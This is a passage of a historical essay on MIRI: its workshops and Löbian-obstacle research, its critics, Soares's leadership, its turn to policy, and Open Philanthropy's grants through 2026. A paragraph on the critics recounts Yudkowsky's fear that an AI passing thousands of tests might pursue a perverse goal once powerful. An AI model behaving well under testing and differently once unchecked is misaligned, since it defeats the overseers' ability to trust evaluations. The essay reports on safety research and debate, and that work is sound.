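The sentence "You give this sentence a probability below 30%" is a paradox for a reasoner with exact knowledge of its own probabilities. If the reasoner gives it 29%, the sentence is true and should get 100%, but if it gives 30%, the sentence is false and should get 0%. Under the reflection principle, the reasoner gives the sentence 30% and is certain that this figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but does not know whether it is below 30%. It thinks there is a 30% chance that it is, which would make the sentence true.

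The proof shows that a consistent set of probabilities exists, but not how to compute it. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said nobody had yet worked out whether an agent could use it to approve a successor. A LessWrong reader soon noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed. Christiano replied that one symbol was missing and that the proof established the intended result. Muehlhauser had hoped for this kind of quick correction when he defended publishing outside journals.

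Other researchers have kept working on the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gave up proofs and obtained basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Abram Demski had attended the institute's July 2013 workshop. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial workaround, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the tiling paper among related work on the limits of self-improvement.

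Yudkowsky did not think the Löbian obstacle was a big barrier to AI. He told the October 2013 meeting that the right theory might avoid it altogether. He considered the problem valuable because it was "crisp and mathy" enough for other people to start on, and because they might learn something from it about how an AI should reason about itself. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, had heard him say this several times and still thought the institute regarded it as a problem that anyone building AI would have to solve.

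### Workshops, recruits and a research agenda

The success of the November workshop persuaded Muehlhauser to hold more. He preferred workshops to immediate hiring because they let the institute try out many researchers and problems cheaply. Under the strategy, each workshop would have four to eight people and cost about $5,000, though most were larger.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Main subject or result |
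|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 1 week | 4 | Probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12 | Progress on probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs and the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Self-reflective agents and the limits of logical knowledge |
| September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Same subjects as July, at Oxford |
| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | Same subjects again; seven technical reports |

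MIRI counted 35 different researchers at its five workshops in 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held faculty posts as assistant professors or higher. Between June and December the institute received 227 serious applications, of which it had so far judged 60 promising.

The institute produced five papers and the seven reports that year. In one paper, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate when each can prove that the other will. Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. The earlier work was limited to some non-technical and philosophical writing and three "somewhat technical" papers. He added that Yudkowsky had done far more research before 2013 without publishing it, a claim outsiders could not check.

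At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among the institute's five full-time staff. In 2014 it hired two workshop participants, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares had prepared for his first workshop by working through several textbooks from a reading list on the institute's website.

Muehlhauser said he was disappointed that almost everyone who came to the workshops was under 30 and had published little. Many people had learned about the problems, but they had done less independent work on them than he had hoped. The leading researchers he spoke to most often complained that the institute's work was not formal or clear enough. Writing the tiling paper had taken about two months of researchers' time, so the institute began asking other writers to explain Yudkowsky's research problems in his place.

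He had also found that people who treated a problem purely as mathematics could work on something close to Friendly AI that was of no use to it. The people who made the most progress were thinking about AI safety. This weakens his argument that mathematicians need not share the institute's concerns, because those who didn't might take up its problems without solving the parts that mattered.

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) conceded that newcomers found it hard to contribute at the workshops. From then on, people who had followed the research for years would do most of the new work, and newcomers would get tutorials. Muehlhauser nevertheless thought the institute had "tested and validated" its new focus and should now expand. The workshops had shown that the institute could produce mathematics and find recruits, but not that the mathematics would make AI safer. Muehlhauser set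 a stretch goal of raising $1.7 million in 2014, but donations fell well short.

The plan also promised an overview of the research for outsiders. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They chose problems that researchers could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specific to safety, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. The question of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor became one of their six topics.

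Soares and Fallenstein justified the theory by comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No real machine can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description makes clear what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone relied on a powerful AI. The analogy assumes that such an account exists and that the people who build AI will use it.

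### The critics

Karnofsky thought the institute was working on the problems too early and with the wrong people. He argued that more advanced AI tools would make the problems easier, and that if they mattered, they would need an academic field like string theory, not a small team that Yudkowsky had trained. He wanted the institute to talk to AI researchers instead of whichever academics it could interest. Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast to leave time for this, and that he could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without someone building an unsafe one first.

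The other objections came from Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky feared that an AI that had made people happy in thousands of tests might fill the universe with smiling faces instead once it was powerful enough. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible.

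During the meeting, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around", and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But Yudkowsky also predicted, largely correctly, that researchers would get such systems to work before they understood what was happening inside them.

They also disagreed about how to involve academics. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a good plain-English description would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem. Yudkowsky thought the institute would have to do 50% to 80% of the work first. Muehlhauser said that engaging academics was already a large part of his job, and that the harder question was how much was safe to publish. He called it "quite a reasonable objection" that a non-profit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built another kind.

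He and Steinhardt returned to the subject in January 2014. According to the notes from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt suggested presenting AI safety as the problem of avoiding unacceptable software errors in increasingly common autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, on "trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people disliked the framing.

Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had contributed a good deal to the decision theory that interested the institute, thought it was neglecting strategy. In a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, he argued that Friendly AI looked so difficult that working on it might do more harm than good, by drawing talented people into work that also helped others build AI. He added that the institute would have no way to stop those people if it later changed its mind, and that an almost Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one. He saw no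 such danger in recruiting people to work on strategy, and asked why the institute did not hold workshops on it.

Muehlhauser replied that most of the institute's publications were about strategy, which it had also paid Shulman to work on for years. He thought that an AI with more safety work behind it would be better than one with less, even if nobody solved the whole problem. When Dai asked what the workshops had taught him about strategy, he answered "very little so far".

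Dai also thought it was crazy that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so many strategic ideas without writing them down. Muehlhauser agreed, but he had tried many ways of getting the ideas written up, and said paying the two men more would not make them write faster. Dai replied that his own quick blog posts on strategy had been easy to write and popular, and Muehlhauser promised to try some. This was Dai's best point. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser concluded that explaining existing ideas was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research, yet the institute still cut back on strategy in its mid-2014 plan.

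Open Philanthropy reviewed the research in 2016, after Muehlhauser left. Its technical advisers and outside academics read recent papers, and Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute had made limited progress on an agenda less promising than other safety research. It compared the output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, but still gave the institute $500,000. Soares was more positive. The institute's Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and Soares considered it serious progress on two or three of the big open problems.

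In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a former research associate of the institute, published his own assessment. He saw the appeal of basic research into how an AI should reason, because nobody had a satisfying explanation. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the work, but felt that these attempts did not capture the institute's views very well. Dewey doubted that the theory would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build, and had more hope for training AI systems to learn from human reasoning.

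## Why did Muehlhauser leave in 2015, and what came after?

By the time Muehlhauser left MIRI, AI risk had become a more respectable subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a success in 2014, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter came out of the conference, and the accompanying list of research priorities cited MIRI's technical agenda extensively. Soares wrote in *Introductions*, his first post as director, that discussion of AI's long-term risks and benefits had "finally hit the mainstream".

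Muehlhauser announced on 6 May 2015 that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, which he would start on 1 June. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, he gave his passion for research as the reason. This is easy to believe, since in 2011 he had been reluctant to give up research to run the institute. He also planned to remain a donor and close adviser, which does not suggest a quarrel.

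Soares was the board's first choice and had its unanimous support. Muehlhauser praised his technical ability, his work ethic and how quickly he picked up new skills. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and had since written a dozen papers, half of them as main author. He had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership job. As in 2011, the institute chose its new director from a very small research staff. Soares counted three researchers that June, with a fourth, Jessica Taylor, due in August.

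### Soares's plans

Soares promised more continuity than change. His main aim was to enlarge the research team, partly through more workshops and a summer fellows programme run with CFAR. In June he answered questions on a forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their money and careers. He said in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that the biggest difference from Muehlhauser's MIRI would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have moved the same way after hiring a few more researchers, and that he himself had opportunities Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier.

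When a reader asked about MIRI's mistakes, Soares mentioned Karnofsky's 2012 critique and listed some lessons that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on. A director should automate or outsource routine work, and should tackle the biggest constraint instead of everything that seems important. He should also rely less on his own theories and more on people who have already done something similar, as Muehlhauser had when reforming the institute. Soares thought MIRI's biggest success was helping to bring AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, to the world's attention. Much of that success came from outreach, which MIRI had scaled back in 2013.

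Soares wanted a realistic version of AIXI within five years. AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideally intelligent agent under assumptions that do not hold in the real world. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He would first need theories of how an agent should reason about actions it does not take and about a world bigger than itself. He called the five-year goal "wildly optimistic" and said he would be thrilled with concrete progress on any one part.

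Another reader asked how MIRI could keep such work relevant without an advanced AI to test it on. Soares replied that mathematics provides its own feedback. When Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute defined an agent that would be indifferent to certain outcomes, Benya Fallenstein found a way to blackmail it. Such feedback shows only whether a definition does what its author wanted. Soares accepted that people could still question whether anyone needed the theory to build a safe AI.

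The most searching question came from a reader whom Soares addressed as Wei, evidently Wei Dai, who had raised similar worries with Muehlhauser in 2013. He asked how MIRI could know that its work wasn't irrelevant, or even harmful because it helped others build unsafe AI. Soares could see only two ways for things to go well. Someone could build an aligned AI, or the world could coordinate on a very large scale to slow down. Both looked hard, but the first seemed slightly more promising. He admitted that MIRI's research might bring advanced AI closer, but he preferred ten years of building on solid theory to twenty years made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". Since he expected the default path to almost always end in disaster, he thought that speeding it up would mostly make the same losses happen sooner. Someone who expects that path to go well half the time has much more to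 lose from a shorter timetable.

### From mathematics to policy

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, it was still concerned about the institute's limited contact with mainstream academia. Apart from Taylor, the staff had very little practical machine learning experience. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. In May 2016, MIRI added a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning.

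In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a new, mostly private programme that involved more engineering. Soares hoped to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind modern neural networks. By December 2020 he had concluded that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This left the institute without a research plan that its two leading figures believed in. MIRI continued some of the older mathematical research, so the failure of the 2017 programme is not direct evidence about the work Muehlhauser had chosen in 2013.

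In 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI since Muehlhauser's time, became chief executive. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares told MIRI's supporters that Bourgon had been running the organisation day to day for many years, that morale had been low, and that he himself had seen few hopeful ways forward. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each his own budget for it.

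MIRI also changed its strategy that year. Bourgon explained in early 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Bourgon had taken part in a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

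This reversed Muehlhauser's 2013 choice of mathematics over public outreach, and meant that MIRI now preferred global coordination, the second of Soares's two paths. One staff member dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing, much as Muehlhauser had, that MIRI had the greater advantage in research. MIRI did not change course again, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

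### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

From 2016, much of MIRI's money came from Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser now worked. It gave MIRI four general support grants totalling about $14.6 million, and a separate $150,000 to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety.

| Year | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Judgement of named staff |
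| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Not stated |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee vote |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee vote |

The first grant was a compromise. Open Philanthropy doubted the value of MIRI's research but was unsure of its own judgement, because it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to assess the work. It also wanted to credit MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and for helping other useful researchers and organisations get started. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Even so, MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date.

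A year later, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction from a researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explained that Open Philanthropy's advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

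Open Philanthropy explained its later grants in less detail. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* refers readers to the earlier pros and cons and explains only that a committee set the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members were staff and trusted outside advisers, who each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals. It admitted that it oversaw these organisations less than it would ideally like, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how closely it had investigated them.

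The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. Together with the money still due from 2019, it covered roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) expected for the next two years. Less than eight months after MIRI announced the grant, Soares declared the main research project a failure. The rising sums are therefore poor evidence that the research was going well, especially as the donor had never been convinced of its value.

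Muehlhauser had promised in 2015 to keep advising and donating to MIRI, so he had an obvious connection to these grants. Open Philanthropy's published explanations of the four general grants do not mention him. The 2016 explanation attributes the judgements mainly to Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Karnofsky, and the committee's members are unnamed. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires the staff who investigate a grant to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves it, so the lack of public disclosure does not mean he broke a rule. There is no public evidence of whether he took part in the decisions or recused himself.

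### Muehlhauser as researcher and grantmaker

Muehlhauser got to do research again. As a research analyst and then senior research analyst, he worked on subjects including the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile. He later returned to management, in charge of grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use AI.

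Open Philanthropy made the case for such grants in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published when Joe Biden was president-elect. One model was the Nunn–Lugar programme, in which the United States paid to secure and dismantle leftover Soviet weapons. Biden had called it "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history", and Open Philanthropy took it as evidence that governments can greatly reduce the danger from a technology. The example is encouraging, but governments already knew what nuclear weapons were and roughly where to find them, while Muehlhauser's team was preparing for AI systems that did not yet exist.

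In November 2024, Muehlhauser explained his team's approach to funding in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a series of forum posts under his old LessWrong username. Most of the money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, and relatively little to campaigns for particular measures, because he was unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were the worst and when they might arrive. The organisations he funded often disagreed and sometimes argued for nearly opposite policies. He did, however, write that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions and needed substantial regulation.

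He also wrote that policy work aimed at conservatives was especially urgent because most people in the field were left of centre. Readers asked whether Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, would fund it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but good proposals were scarce. One critic replied that most readers of the original post would have missed the restriction, and that it discouraged people from starting such projects. If the critic is right, the donor's preferences partly caused the shortage of proposals, and Muehlhauser's years of searching don't rule that out.

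In a later post, Muehlhauser compared his views with Yudkowsky's. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to believe that if anyone builds superintelligence "under anything close to current conditions", probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He was less sure once he took account of what other thoughtful people believed. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood future technology. Yudkowsky has been harsher about the disagreement, arguing that Open Philanthropy underestimated both how soon such AI might come and how likely it was to be fatal, and that these mistakes determined who received money.

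Muehlhauser welcomed loud public argument of the kind MIRI now practises, because he thought lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he gave most of the credit for concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for AI developers, AI companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips. He funds this kind of work, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and he did not try to show how much these measures had reduced the danger. He conceded that writings on AI risk had years earlier influenced many of the people involved.

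### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, and it spread its AI funding across different approaches because it had no single theory of how to make AI go well. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, invited people anywhere in the world to propose AI governance projects, including research and training programmes.

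Spending on AI has since grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, and projects over $1 billion in 2026. It gives no separate total for governance. One grant that Muehlhauser recommended with a colleague, Catherine Brewer, provides $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. That is about $23 million a year, nearly fourteen times what MIRI spent in his last year there.

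The growth may make the field more dependent on the companies it is supposed to watch. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that money for independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of AI companies. This mainly concerns future money, since Good Ventures still supplied most of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

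In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of its work on American AI policy. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) explains that Muehlhauser had run this work and helped recruit Watney to take it over. Muehlhauser is now managing director for AI governance and international policy. His team may still make some grants in the United States, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them.
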